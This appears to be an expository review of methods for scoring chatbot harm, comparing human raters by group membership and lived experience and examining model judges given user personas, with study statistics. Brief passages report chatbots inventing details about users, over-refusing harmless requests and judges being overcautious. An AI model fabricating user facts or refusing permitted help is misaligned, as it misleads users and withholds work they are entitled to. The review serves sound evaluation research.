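Kim and colleagues trained that classifier and others to recognise bullying, using labels from either the people who wrote the posts or the students. They tested both versions on new posts, treating the topic each writer had chosen as the correct answer. The results for one common type of classifier follow.

| Trained on | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' labels | 61% | 72% | 61% |
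| Students' labels | 80% | 29% | 60% |

The test favours the version trained on authors' labels, and a classifier that has seen fewer examples of bullying would be expected to predict it less often. But a developer who looked only at accuracy would think the two versions were equally good. Kim and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter more. A peer-support service should prefer the authors' labels, because missing a bullied teenager is worse than offering help to one who doesn't need it. A game where swearing is common might prefer the students' labels, to avoid banning players by mistake.

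Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, also concludes that whether raters need to share the victims' background depends on the task. If the rulebook is precise, he thinks unrelated raters will do, because they will mostly agree. If it leaves the definition of hate partly to the raters, people with an insider's perspective can contribute more. He seems right about agreement but too relaxed about accuracy. The TalkLife students became more consistent after writing their own rulebook, but it did not bring them close to the authors. Whoever writes the rules decides what raters will overlook, so affected people may be more useful writing the rules than rating.

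### Raters of the same age, gender and race

In the emotion study, raters who shared the author's demographic traits did slightly better. Individual in-group raters averaged an F1 of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for out-group raters, and the difference is probably not due to chance.

One result makes the gap look far bigger. When Li and colleagues scored each panel post by post, the median F1 was 0.29 for in-group panels and zero for out-group panels. On at least half of the posts, the out-group panel agreed on none of the emotions the post's author had ticked. This is largely an effect of voting, because an emotion counted only if a majority of the panel ticked it. With 28 emotions to choose from, slightly worse judgment can leave a panel of three with no correct answer. A tester who uses small panels to look for distress should record what each rater noticed, because a majority vote discards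 anything that only one rater noticed.

There were too few posts to show whether age, gender or race mattered most. Nor did it help much to give the models this information. When the researchers told them the author's age, gender and race, statistical tests detected a change in F1, but the median stayed at 0.40. (Asking a model to answer as a member of the group is a different technique.)

For hostile speech, the effect of group membership is larger and its direction varies. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups often targeted for abuse in the United States. A language model had written the original statements, and the researchers used another model to place many of them in a short conversation. Three members of the target group and three other people rated from 1 to 5 how toxic each post would be to that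 group, and scores above 3 counted as toxic.

In-group and out-group raters disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Suvarna and colleagues call it *missed harm* when out-group raters accept a post that the in-group considers toxic, and *amplified harm* when out-group raters object to a post that the in-group considers harmless.

| Group that the post is about | More common error of outsiders |
|---|---|
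| Women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people, Black people | Amplified harm |
| Asian people | Missed harm |
| Latino, Mexican and Muslim people | Neither; about equal |

Overall, outsiders overestimated harm more often than they missed it. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become especially alert to abuse of some groups, which would explain why outsiders overestimate harm to those groups. When the raters saw a post within a conversation, they missed harm more often for most groups.

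Some of the 27.5% must be noise, because two panels of three will often disagree even if they come from the same population. If 40% of people in each group would call a post toxic and each panel decides by majority, the two panels will disagree 46% of the time. But noise can't easily explain why outsiders were too lenient about one group and too severe about another. A tester who knows only that the raters are outsiders can't tell whether to raise or lower their scores.

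The researchers also tested whether it matters whose ratings a model learns from. They trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on different sets of ratings and checked each copy against in-group verdicts on 669 new posts.

| Ratings used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Out-group | 72.3% |
| Both groups, by majority | 74.9% |
| In-group | 75.2% |

Training on in-group ratings gave the best results, as expected, because the in-group's verdicts were also the standard. It beat training on mixed ratings by two posts out of 669 and training on out-group ratings by about 19. Out-group ratings alone produced almost three quarters of the improvement. For a developer with a small budget, these results support adding some in-group raters to a panel, but they don't show that using only in-group raters is worth a large extra cost.

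It is also unclear how far these findings apply to the borrower. Neither study matched raters to people by experience of debt, illness or crisis, which more often make a chatbot's reply dangerous. A rater of her age, gender and race might understand her tone better without knowing what it is like to get a letter from a lender.

### Guessing what other people would mind

A rater who scores how toxic a post is to her own group is still partly guessing how other people would react. Some researchers have separated this guess from the rater's own reaction by asking raters first about themselves and then about somebody else.

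In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) had about 750 Democrats, Republicans and Independents rate 2,310 comments from the YouTube channels of three news networks. Raters reported whether each comment they read offended them and whether it would offend members of the other two groups, which the researchers call *vicarious offense*. Every comment had raters from all three groups, so the researchers could compare the guesses about each group with that group's own answers.

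Democrats and Independents predicted each other's reactions reasonably well, but both did badly at predicting what would offend Republicans. Republicans were the worst at predicting the other groups' reactions. Democrats and Independents agreed with each other more about what Republicans would find offensive than any other two groups agreed about a third. A panel of both groups would look reliable because its members agreed, but they would make mostly the same mistakes.

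Opposing parties may have particular reasons to misunderstand each other, so raters might better understand people in debt, whom few raters see as opponents. But the study shows that people can easily mistake a shared picture of an absent group for knowledge of it.

In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked similar questions about AI-generated images, many of them violent, sexual or stereotyped. Each of 637 raters saw about 50 images and answered "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?" The table shows the average answers on a scale from 0 to 4.

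| Raters | Harm to oneself | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |

Every group thought others would find the images more harmful than they did themselves. The question about others doesn't define "others", so it has no exact right answer, but the raters' own reactions offer a rough check. Men expected others to rate the harm at 1.13 and women expected 1.21, while men's own ratings averaged 0.77 and women's averaged 0.98. If "others" meant people like their fellow raters, both men and women overestimated.

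They may not have meant that. Some of their comments mention people with particular histories, such as women who had been sexually harassed at work and might find an image traumatic. These raters seem to have had a vulnerable viewer in mind, while others may have been thinking of the average person. A tester who asks only "How harmful is this?" can't tell how much a rating reflects the rater's own reaction, a guess about most people or a guess about the most vulnerable. Wang and colleagues recommend asking separately about harm to oneself and harm to others, and specifying which others would be better still.

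Women and Black raters reported more harm to themselves than men and white raters did. The gap between women and men hardly changed when the researchers left out 350 sexual or gender-related images, and neither did the gap between white raters and the rest when they then left out 200 images about race or nationality. So degrading images of women or Black people don't seem to explain most of the difference. Bringing in women only for images of women, and Black raters only for images of Black people, would miss their different reactions to other images.

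### Raters who have been through it

A rater who has been in serious debt seems a better choice for judging a borrower's position than one who only shares the borrower's age and gender. There is good evidence that people who have been through a hardship are more sympathetic to others facing it. Ruttan and colleagues review earlier research in which people who had suffered from acne felt more compassion for an adolescent with acne, and people who had been abused as children were more likely to say they would step in if they saw a child being abused.

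Sympathy isn't the same as accuracy, and studies that measured accuracy have had discouraging results. In the four Amsterdam studies in which people watched women describe painful episodes from their lives, Israelashvili and colleagues also asked viewers how familiar they were with such an experience. They had predicted that familiarity would help, but in all four studies, viewers who had been through something similar were less accurate about the speaker's emotions. An earlier, smaller study found that women who had given birth were no better than other people at judging the feelings of new mothers.

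In the last of the four studies, viewers with a similar experience were more upset after the video, which partly explained why they did worse. They may have been reliving their own break-up instead of listening to hers. These findings are correlations, since researchers can't randomly assign people to have had an unfaithful partner. The stories were also about fairly common troubles. Having had a condition that most people know nothing about, such as psychosis, might be more of an advantage.

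Past experience can also make people harsher. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, first showed this at a polar plunge, where people enter icy water. They had 54 participants read about Pat, who joins a plunge but gives up because he can't stand the cold. Those who read the story before their own plunge rated their compassion for Pat at 4.6 out of 7 and their contempt at 1.9. Those who read it up to a week afterwards rated their compassion at 3.5 and their contempt at 3.0.

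Those who had taken the plunge may simply have learned that it wasn't so bad. To test this, the researchers included people who were still going through an ordeal and so had the same information as those who had finished it. In one experiment, students judged an employee who became too tired to finish a gruelling memory test. Some had just sat 20 minutes of the test, some had taken it a week earlier, and some had never taken it. In another, adults judged an unemployed man who gave up looking for work and started selling drugs.

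| | Never went through it | Got through it | Going through it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's competence, 0 to 100 | 47 | 42 | 54 |
| Compassion for the unemployed man, 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

People who were going through the same hardship were the kindest, and those who had got through it were the harshest. Both groups knew the hardship firsthand, so that knowledge doesn't by itself explain the harshness. Ruttan and colleagues attribute the difference to the empathy gap. People remember that a bad time was bad, but they can't bring back the feeling, and they also know that they coped. The hardship therefore seems easier to overcome than it was, and someone who fails to overcome it seems to have less excuse. Consistent with this, people who had once been unemployed thought unemployment was less difficult to overcome than the other two groups did, which partly accounted for their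 lower compassion.

This seems to contradict the earlier findings of sympathy, but the fourth experiment shows how both can be true. In it, 323 people read about a bullied pupil who either put up with the bullying or lost control and injured the bullies and some bystanders. When he put up with it, people who had been bullied themselves felt slightly more compassion than people who hadn't (6.0 against 5.7). When he lashed out, they felt less (4.9 against 5.4). In a third version the pupil was just as violent, but out of grief for a dead sibling, and having been bullied made no difference to how much compassion people felt. So former victims were harsher on someone who failed to endure what they had endured, rather than on violence or weakness in general.

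Most earlier studies found sympathy because they asked about people in the middle of an ordeal, with no suggestion that those people were coping badly.

The case is plausible, but the differences are modest, and several of the key ones are barely statistically significant. In the experiments on the employee and the unemployed man, the researchers compared people who had got through the same hardship with the other two groups combined, so those tests don't establish that this group was harsher than people with no experience. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign past unemployment or bullying. People who have found work again may have had an easier time than those still looking, in which case they could be remembering their own experience quite accurately. All of the experiments measured how kindly people judged the other person, so they don't show who was right about how that person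 felt.

The two lines of research also give almost opposite reasons for doubt. The Amsterdam viewers did worse partly because the stories upset them, while the people who had taken the plunge were harsh because they could no longer feel what it was like. Both may happen, depending on the material. Hearing a real woman talk for several minutes about her break-up could revive an old feeling that a paragraph about an invented man named Pat does not. If so, a former debtor is more at risk of coldness when he reads a short persona, and of being overwhelmed by his own memories when he reads a long, vivid conversation.

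Many chatbot tests involve users who fail to cope, such as those who drink again, skip their medication or take out a third loan to pay off the second. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to take out that third loan and she does. A rater who once got out of debt might think she should have known better and score the encouragement as a minor fault. He might be more understanding than most raters if the transcript instead showed her struggling but still paying each bill. Nobody has tested whether harm scores shift this way, but a tester could find out by giving both versions of the transcript to former debtors and other raters.

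Testers are unlikely to suspect a problem. Ruttan and colleagues described the violent pupil to 112 people and asked which of two teachers would punish him more leniently, one who had overcome bullying as a teenager or one who had never been bullied. Ninety-nine chose the teacher who had been bullied, including 42 of the 45 people who had been bullied themselves.

There is also some evidence that experience makes raters stricter with harmful material. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 requests to an AI system for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. People who had experienced more online abuse gave higher scores. This is compatible with the experiments on hardship, because the raters were judging requests and had no struggling person to blame.

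In the same data, however, 13 demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the researchers also accounted for combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained about 27%. Traits were bound to explain a small share because the requests varied so widely, from innocent to appalling. A difference of a few points between raters can still matter for a borderline reply. But a rater's background predicts rather little about how she will score a particular item, so testers who recruit people with lived experience should check those raters' judgments as they would anyone else's.

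### Reading distressing material all day

Raters also gain experience from the work itself. Campbell, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Too much experience* (2014) that some experience with something often helps people predict how others will react to it, but too much can make their predictions worse. This happens because repeated exposure desensitizes people, and they still use their own weakened reactions to predict how someone new to the material will react.

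Duke University's *Experience Doesn't Always Make You an Expert* (2014) describes five experiments. One used two photographs of the singer Lady Gaga, one in a leather outfit and one in nothing but crime-scene tape. Some participants saw the first picture repeatedly, and others the second. Both groups then saw both pictures and predicted which would shock a first-time viewer more. Each group expected the picture it had seen repeatedly to be less shocking. A difference between the pictures can't explain this, because the two groups erred in opposite directions. Other experiments produced similar results with annoying noises and with humour, including a joke that people copied out five times.

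Campbell says the same happens to people who know that others have seen much less of the material. So reminding a rater that the user is reading a cruel reply for the first time may not be enough. The experiments used mild material over short periods, but the error depends on reactions fading, which can also happen with strong material.

Desensitization can lower raters' harm scores and also distort comparisons between chatbots. Suppose a rater's harm scores drift down steadily by one point over 200 transcripts. If she reads 100 from chatbot A and then 100 equally harmful ones from chatbot B, B will look half a point safer. Mixing the transcripts at random removes the false difference, but both averages will still be half a point too low. To correct that, the tester needs either some scores from people who are fresh to the material or smaller workloads. Weerasooriya and colleagues gave their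 raters batches of only 30 comments, about a third of which nearly all automated filters had rated inoffensive. They did this to limit stress, but it may also have kept the raters more sensitive.

People who work with vulnerable users have had far more exposure to distress than any crowd worker, which may be one reason clinicians tend to underestimate pain. Excluding professionals for this reason would be a mistake, because the evidence on desensitization concerns feelings, and a harm score often depends on what the user does next and what happens to her as a result. A debt adviser who has advised hundreds of people after a lender turned them down may no longer notice how much a blunt "No" hurts, but she may still have a much better idea than the borrower of how many of them go on to borrow from a worse lender.

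## Telling a model judge about the user

A debt adviser reading a borrower's transcript can draw on years of other people's cases, while a model judge has only its training and whatever the tester puts in the prompt. In the simplest arrangement, the judge uses the persona as information about the user, such as that they owe money, have no savings and live alone, but keeps its own standpoint rather than answering as the user. Judges given such facts score replies very differently from judges without them, but it is harder to tell whether their scores are more accurate.

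### From 5 down to 3

Kempermann and colleagues had a judge score the same answers with and without a user persona, and the results show how much the facts about the user matter. The answers came from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. There were 72 personas, three for each level of vulnerability in each theme. The table gives the average safety scores out of 7.

| Answers from | No persona | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
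|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, finance | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, finance | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, finance | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5, health | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, health | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, health | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

For highly vulnerable users, the score fell by about two points in every row, from "safe" (5) to "somewhat unsafe" (3). It rose slightly for low-vulnerability users. Without a persona, the judge scored financial advice roughly as it did for medium-vulnerability users, and health advice roughly as it did for low-vulnerability users.

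In some cases the lower score is clearly more sensible. One persona, Aisha, is a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia and is still in therapy. Asked how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan, the chatbot recommends eating slightly less than you burn, weighing yourself once or twice a week and measuring your waist every two weeks. At the very end, it suggests that anyone with a history of disordered eating check with a professional. This is ordinary advice for most people, but the weighing and measuring could trigger a relapse in Aisha, and a judge without information about her anorexia has no basis for lowering the score.

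However, the two scorings differed in their instructions as well as in the persona. The context-aware instructions let the judge give scores one point lower than the ordinary rules suggested for highly vulnerable users, and one point higher for users of low vulnerability. The context-blind instructions allowed neither adjustment. If the judge always made these adjustments, they produced about half of the two-point fall for highly vulnerable users and could account for the whole rise for users of low vulnerability.

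The scales also changed. With a persona, a reply earned full marks for safeguards only if they fitted that user perfectly, and the example for a "moderate" likelihood of harm was generic advice that ignores the user's constraints. The chatbots knew nothing about the user, so their advice was almost bound to be generic. Part of the fall in scores may therefore reflect a lack of tailoring rather than danger. The same wording applied to users of low vulnerability, whose scores didn't fall, but their extra point may have hidden the penalty for generic advice.

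Kempermann and colleagues take the consistent pattern across chatbots and topics as preliminary evidence that the judge is reliable. But a single judge scored everything, so a consistent bias would have produced the same pattern. The study shows that safety scores depend heavily on what the judge is told about the user. Without ratings from experts or affected users, it can't show whether a score of 3 is more accurate than a 5 or the judge merely became more cautious.

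### When users describe themselves

Real users often mention their circumstances, which might lead the chatbot to give safer advice. To test this, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. For each theme, ten professionals ranked the facts by how much they mattered for safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts in health and 3.75 in finance.

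Including five facts about the user in the question narrowed the gap between the judge's scores with and without the persona, but did not close it. For highly vulnerable users, the average gap shrank from about 1.8 points to 0.8 in finance, and from just over 2 to 1.4 in health. The one-point allowance is large enough to explain all of the remaining gap in finance and most of it in health. Both versions of the judge's instructions included the user's question, so the "context-blind" judge also received the five facts, and their absence can't explain the remaining gap.

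The rankings also show that choosing facts for a persona can be hard. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement among the professionals was 0.84 for debt but only 0.15 for drinking and other risky habits. Two testers who consulted different professionals about a user who drinks might therefore end up with quite different personas.

### Facts from real conversations

Invented personas may exaggerate the problem, since researchers write them to describe people at risk. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, avoided this by using chat histories that 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated for research. These included 15,555 conversations about health. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored the replies on Kempermann and colleagues' scale, first without and then with a profile of what the user had revealed in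 earlier conversations.

Without the profile, the judge gave 21% to 26% of conversations in each country a score of 3 or less, which is the high-risk band. Adding the profile raised this share by 13 to 17 percentage points. The judge had rated fitness conversations among the safest, but with the profile it rated them among the riskiest, because advice to fast or lift heavy weights can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a recent operation.

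With the user's profile, the judge rated as high-risk about one in four conversations that had seemed safe without it. That is about 19 in every 100 conversations overall, more than the net rise in high-risk ratings, so a few in every 100 must have moved the other way. Either some facts in the profile made a reply look safer or the judge's scores vary a little between runs.

There is little evidence that these verdicts are correct. One of the researchers read 400 of the conversations and found a concrete fault in all 128 that the judge had rated high-risk. But a reader looking for a fault in a long health conversation will often find one, and no clinician checked the scores. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore treat the scores as measures of risk rather than of actual harm. Unlike invented personas, donors could at least say which advice they followed and what happened as a result.

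### Telling the chatbot instead

Most benchmarks of user-specific safety give the user's details to the chatbot as well, and measure whether its replies improve. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents 14,000 scenarios in seven areas of life, each with up to ten facts about the user, such as age, job, mental health and current emotion. When six chatbots received these facts, their average score rose from 2.79 to 4.00 out of 5. A system that asked users an average of 2.7 questions before answering achieved much of this gain, so a few well-chosen facts may be enough.

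These scores combine safety with fit, because one of the three things the judge rated was how well the reply suited the user. A chatbot without information about the user is bound to score badly on fit. The same problem affects *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), which tested eight models that can read images. Without the user's background, their replies scored near the bottom of the scale on personalisation and on reasoning about the user's own risks. *CASTLE* (2026) extends the approach to students, using 92,908 scenarios in Chinese and English. It also reports serious failures when chatbots lack the student's details.

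*The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) has a more useful design for testers who want to know why a judge gave a low score. Litvak and Liu wrote 30 requests for advice and listed, for each, the two or three facts that could change whether the advice was safe. For someone who wants to train for a marathon, these include a heart condition or persistent pain. Only the judge, GPT-5.2, saw the list, so it could check whether the chatbot had used or asked about a particular fact, instead of having to work out what might matter. However, the judge will tend to overlook any danger that is not on the list.

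Litvak and Liu also found that chatbots given facts about the user invented further details in 3.7% to 11.7% of replies, compared with 1% or less when they were given none. They also mentioned fewer of the things they still didn't know. If judges behave similarly, a judge that reads a short persona of Aisha might assume that nobody at home keeps an eye on her meals. Testers could ask the judge to list the facts it relied on, then reject any that aren't in the persona.

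### Using the facts or reacting to a label

A judge's score may fall because the judge has connected a fact about the user to something in the reply, or because words such as "vulnerable" tend to go with low scores, whatever the reply says.

In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) told six chatbots that the user was a teenager and asked for films or series to watch. Qwen3.5-27B gave unsuitable recommendations 80% of the time, often suggesting titles with adult ratings, but it gave no unsuitable answers to requests about sex or drugs. Replacing a harmless adjective in the request with "explicit" or "naughty" cut its rate of unsuitable answers by 57 percentage points, largely because it refused more often. Four other chatbots also improved, while Gemini 3 Flash got much worse. Refusing more often is reasonable because the new word changes the request, but the user's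 age should have been enough to rule out adult films in either version.

The main judge in that study was also Qwen3.5-27B, so the model flagged its own recommendations. As a judge, it was asked directly whether the reply suited a teenager. This suggests that a model may use a fact when asked about it but neglect it when it is only background.

Some judges hardly respond to a new definition of "unsafe". *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on whether requests to a chatbot were safe. Explaining recent slang or events that were probably new to the judges raised their F1 by 0.06 on average, and irrelevant explanations did little damage. But when the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe" in ways that should have reversed over 15% of verdicts, only about 5% changed. The judges followed the new rules more than twice as well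 when they had to sort requests into "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe". A tester who defines harm as harm to a particular user may therefore still get verdicts based on the judge's usual definition, though neutral category names might help.

Irrelevant labels can sway model judges. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that meaningless labels on two candidate answers considerably shifted the verdicts of several small open models, and that one way of structuring the judge's task almost eliminated the effect. Most safety tests use much stronger judges, so whether those judges have the same problem needs to be checked.

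A tester can check by changing the persona one piece at a time. The table shows invented scores from three imaginary judges for the weight-loss advice to Aisha.

| What the judge reads | Uses the facts | Reacts to the word "vulnerable" | Is cautious about anyone described |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Irrelevant facts: she is left-handed and plays chess | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| "The user is vulnerable", with no details | 4 | 3 | 3 |
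| Her history of anorexia, without the word | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Her history and the word | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Her history, with a reply that advises regular meals and no dieting | 6 | 5 | 3 |

In the third row, a judge told only that the user is "vulnerable" should lower its score somewhat, because the advice is worse for vulnerable people on average. The fourth and fifth rows are a better test, because the word should make no difference once the judge has the details. Since the word alone can lower the score, the instructions should avoid it in every version, whereas those of Kempermann and colleagues mention the user's vulnerabilities repeatedly.

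The last row uses a reply that would score 5 without a persona. Aisha's history makes dieting advice more dangerous but advice to eat regular meals more valuable. A judge that lowers the scores for both kinds of advice is reacting to the user and ignoring the reply. There are similar pairs for debt. Having no savings makes it riskier to put an inheritance into shares and wiser to keep some of it easily accessible.

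An existing benchmark contains part of this test. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,507 requests with users for whom an answer would be dangerous, such as someone with an eating disorder who asks how long a person can go without food. It also paired 429 requests from the same pool with a healthy user's profile. A chatbot should refuse the users at risk and help the healthy ones. If the benchmark had included only users at risk, a model that refused everybody would have scored highest. On average, the 18 models refused 18.6% of requests from users at risk and 18.4% from healthy users, so the profile seems to have made almost no difference. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 64% and 31% respectively. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may well do better, but comparing the two groups is just as useful for testing judges.

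A judge could pass all these tests and still score every reply a point too low. The tester can detect this only by comparing the judge's scores with someone else's.

### How closely judges match clinicians

In mental health, that person is usually a clinician. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked the model judge in VERA-MH on 90 simulated conversations, with users ranging from no suicide risk to immediate danger. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five points, including whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human help. The clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Four model judges agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict at 0.77 to 0.82, about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other.

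The judges did less well at catching the worst behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest agreement, 0.82, but found only 77% of the cases that the clinicians rated as having high potential for harm. GPT-5.2, with an agreement of 0.78, found 85%. The differences in agreement could be due to chance, but a tester who chose a judge by agreement alone would have picked the one that missed the most of these cases.

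In 27.5% of the clinicians' disagreements, one clinician saw best practice where another saw high potential for harm. All six worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and trained together on its scoring guide, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less.

Three psychiatrists in another study agreed far less. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had them rate 360 chatbot replies on eight five-point scales after 90 minutes of training. The *intraclass correlation*, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies, was 0.16 for the likelihood of harm, 0.19 for its severity, and no higher than 0.30 on any scale. This statistic is also lower when the replies are all of similar quality, but that can't explain how systematic the disagreements were. For example, when rating whether the chatbot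 had made its limits clear, one psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2, including nearly all of those a colleague had given a 4.

In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their scores with different ideas of good care. One mainly considered whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat and not try again. The third wanted chatbots to state explicitly that they are not professionals. They disagreed more about replies on suicide than about replies on attention deficit disorder, so the expert standard was less reliable on the topic where testers need it most.

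The two studies' results probably differ because the judgments were different. Bentley and colleagues broke each judgment into concrete items, such as whether the chatbot gave a crisis line when the user needed one, while Jafari and colleagues asked how severe the harm might be. Checklists make clinicians and models agree, but they measure whether the chatbot did what the guide recommends. A user can be given a crisis line number and still feel dismissed, or never call it.

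Where judges and clinicians differ, neither is consistently stricter.

| Study | Judge compared with clinicians |
|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues, GPT-4o as judge | Harsher and more lenient equally often |
| *PatientAgentBench* | Stricter, by 0.95 points on clinical safety |
| Afrasyab | Mostly more lenient |

*PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants, nevertheless reports strong agreement, because it counts scores within one point of each other as agreeing. By that measure, a judge that scored every reply one point lower than the clinicians did would agree with them 100% of the time. The clinicians were within a point of one another in 63% to 93% of cases, depending on the question. The judge's strictness matters because it is about as large as the gap that remained in Kempermann and colleagues' study after users had disclosed five facts, although the scales may not be comparable.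 Afrasyab, by contrast, treats model-judged safety rates as optimistic.

Even the balance in the first row hides differences between criteria. GPT-4o was harsher than the clinicians about whether the chatbot guided users to human care, and more lenient about whether it checked for suicidal thoughts. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) therefore measures a judge's ranking of replies, its match with clinicians' scores and its leniency separately. *MHSafeEval* (2026) shows why separate measures are needed. Its judge agreed with human annotators on 78% to 87% of counselling dialogues, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39, and the researchers had already left out the dialogues on which an annotator was neutral.

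High agreement with clinicians is also weak evidence that a judge uses a persona well, because the clinicians often rate without one. In the VERA-MH study, the clinicians and the judges saw only the conversation, not the profile behind the simulated user. The clinicians' estimates of suicide risk differed from the profile in 28% of ratings, and nine in ten of those estimates were too low. The simulated user may not have conveyed the danger, but a rater with the profile would have known about it.

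The strictest psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues complained of the same lack of information, saying that the risk depends on the user's isolation, access to help and next steps. Testers could show clinicians the replies first without the persona and then with it, as Kempermann and colleagues did with their judge. The judge's drop from 5 to 3 for Aisha would look justified if the clinicians also lowered their scores by two points, but mostly overcautious if they lowered them by only half a point.

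## Asking a model to answer as the user

A clinician who reads Aisha's history still judges the weight-loss advice as a clinician. A tester can also tell a model to be Aisha and report how the advice affects her. This is *persona prompting*, instructing a model to answer as a described person or group member would. The wording differs only slightly from the instructions for a context-aware judge, but the model's task is to respond as Aisha rather than to assess the advice in light of her history.

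The tester writes the persona as an instruction, such as "You are a 34-year-old woman. You owe $9,000, have no savings and have nobody to borrow from." She adds the chatbot's answer about the loan and asks, "How upset does this make you, from 1 to 7?" The model gives an answer that its training makes likely after such a description. Answers can vary from run to run, so the tester may collect 100 and treat them as the answers of 100 borrowers. If the model also writes the borrower's side of the conversation, it is a *simulated user*, like the teenagers in SAFE-Teen.

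A judge that has the same facts but keeps its own standpoint can point out that the interest will ruin the borrower, even if she doesn't realise it. A model that plays her convincingly should miss what she misses, and might approve of a warm reply that encourages her to borrow. Persona prompting is therefore a reasonable way to try to estimate how a reply feels to the user or what she will do next, but a poor way to find out whether she ends up worse off.

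### Which human errors carry over

A model has no current hunger, pain or calm to project onto the user, so the usual explanation of the empathy gap can't apply to it directly. It also shouldn't become less sensitive to cruel replies over a day of reading them, as long as the tester starts a new session for each transcript.

Models could still acquire the same error from their training text, though this is conjecture. People wrote most of that text, and they probably described many of their worst moments after calming down. Like the excluded ball-game players, they may have remembered their distress as milder than it was, and a model trained on their accounts may understate it too.

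*Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that language models did well on standard tests of understanding other people's feelings but scored lower than humans on tests of sharing them. A judge doesn't need that second kind of empathy to estimate how strong a feeling is.

A model's default answer, the one it gives without a persona, is a closer counterpart to the human habit of starting from one's own view. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) reviews research finding that this default tends towards the majority view. People consistently adjust too little, whereas a persona hardly changes a model's answers on some tasks and changes them far too much on others.

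The table separates what researchers have measured from what is still a guess.

| Possible source of error in a model | Measured | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|
| Present hunger, pain or calm | Nothing to measure, since a model has none | Models inherit understatement from calm writers |
| Default to the average user | Default answers lean towards the majority view | This hides harm to vulnerable users in particular |
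| Text about a group by outsiders | Some personas sound more like outsiders' imitations than like group members | The training text is the cause |
| Stereotypes | Models rely heavily on a few traits of the persona | They do the same with debt or illness |
| Training that favours agreeable answers | Simulated users are politer and easier to please than people | This training is the cause |
| Training that favours cautious answers | Some models see prejudice in harmless comments | This training is the cause |

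### Sounding like an outsider

Blind authors often write without mentioning that they are blind, so sighted people may have written much of the text that contains the words "blind person". A model told to speak as a blind person could then reproduce what sighted people imagine a blind person would say. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether models do this. Their 3,200 participants covered 16 identities. Some answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then had four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answer as members of each group, and used six measures to check which set of human answers the models' answers more closely resembled.

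One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. With four models and six measures, there were 24 comparisons for each group. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of the 24 for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. The six measures overlap, so the comparisons are not independent, but one odd measure is unlikely to explain the pattern. When answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 focused on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border, though a blind person might well have discussed immigration itself.

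Wang and colleagues also had the models judge whether messages were toxic, a task closer to harm scoring. They found no sign of outsiders' views in these judgments, because changing the persona barely changed the answers. This is only mildly reassuring, since a persona that doesn't change a rating can't help a tester find out what a particular user would mind.

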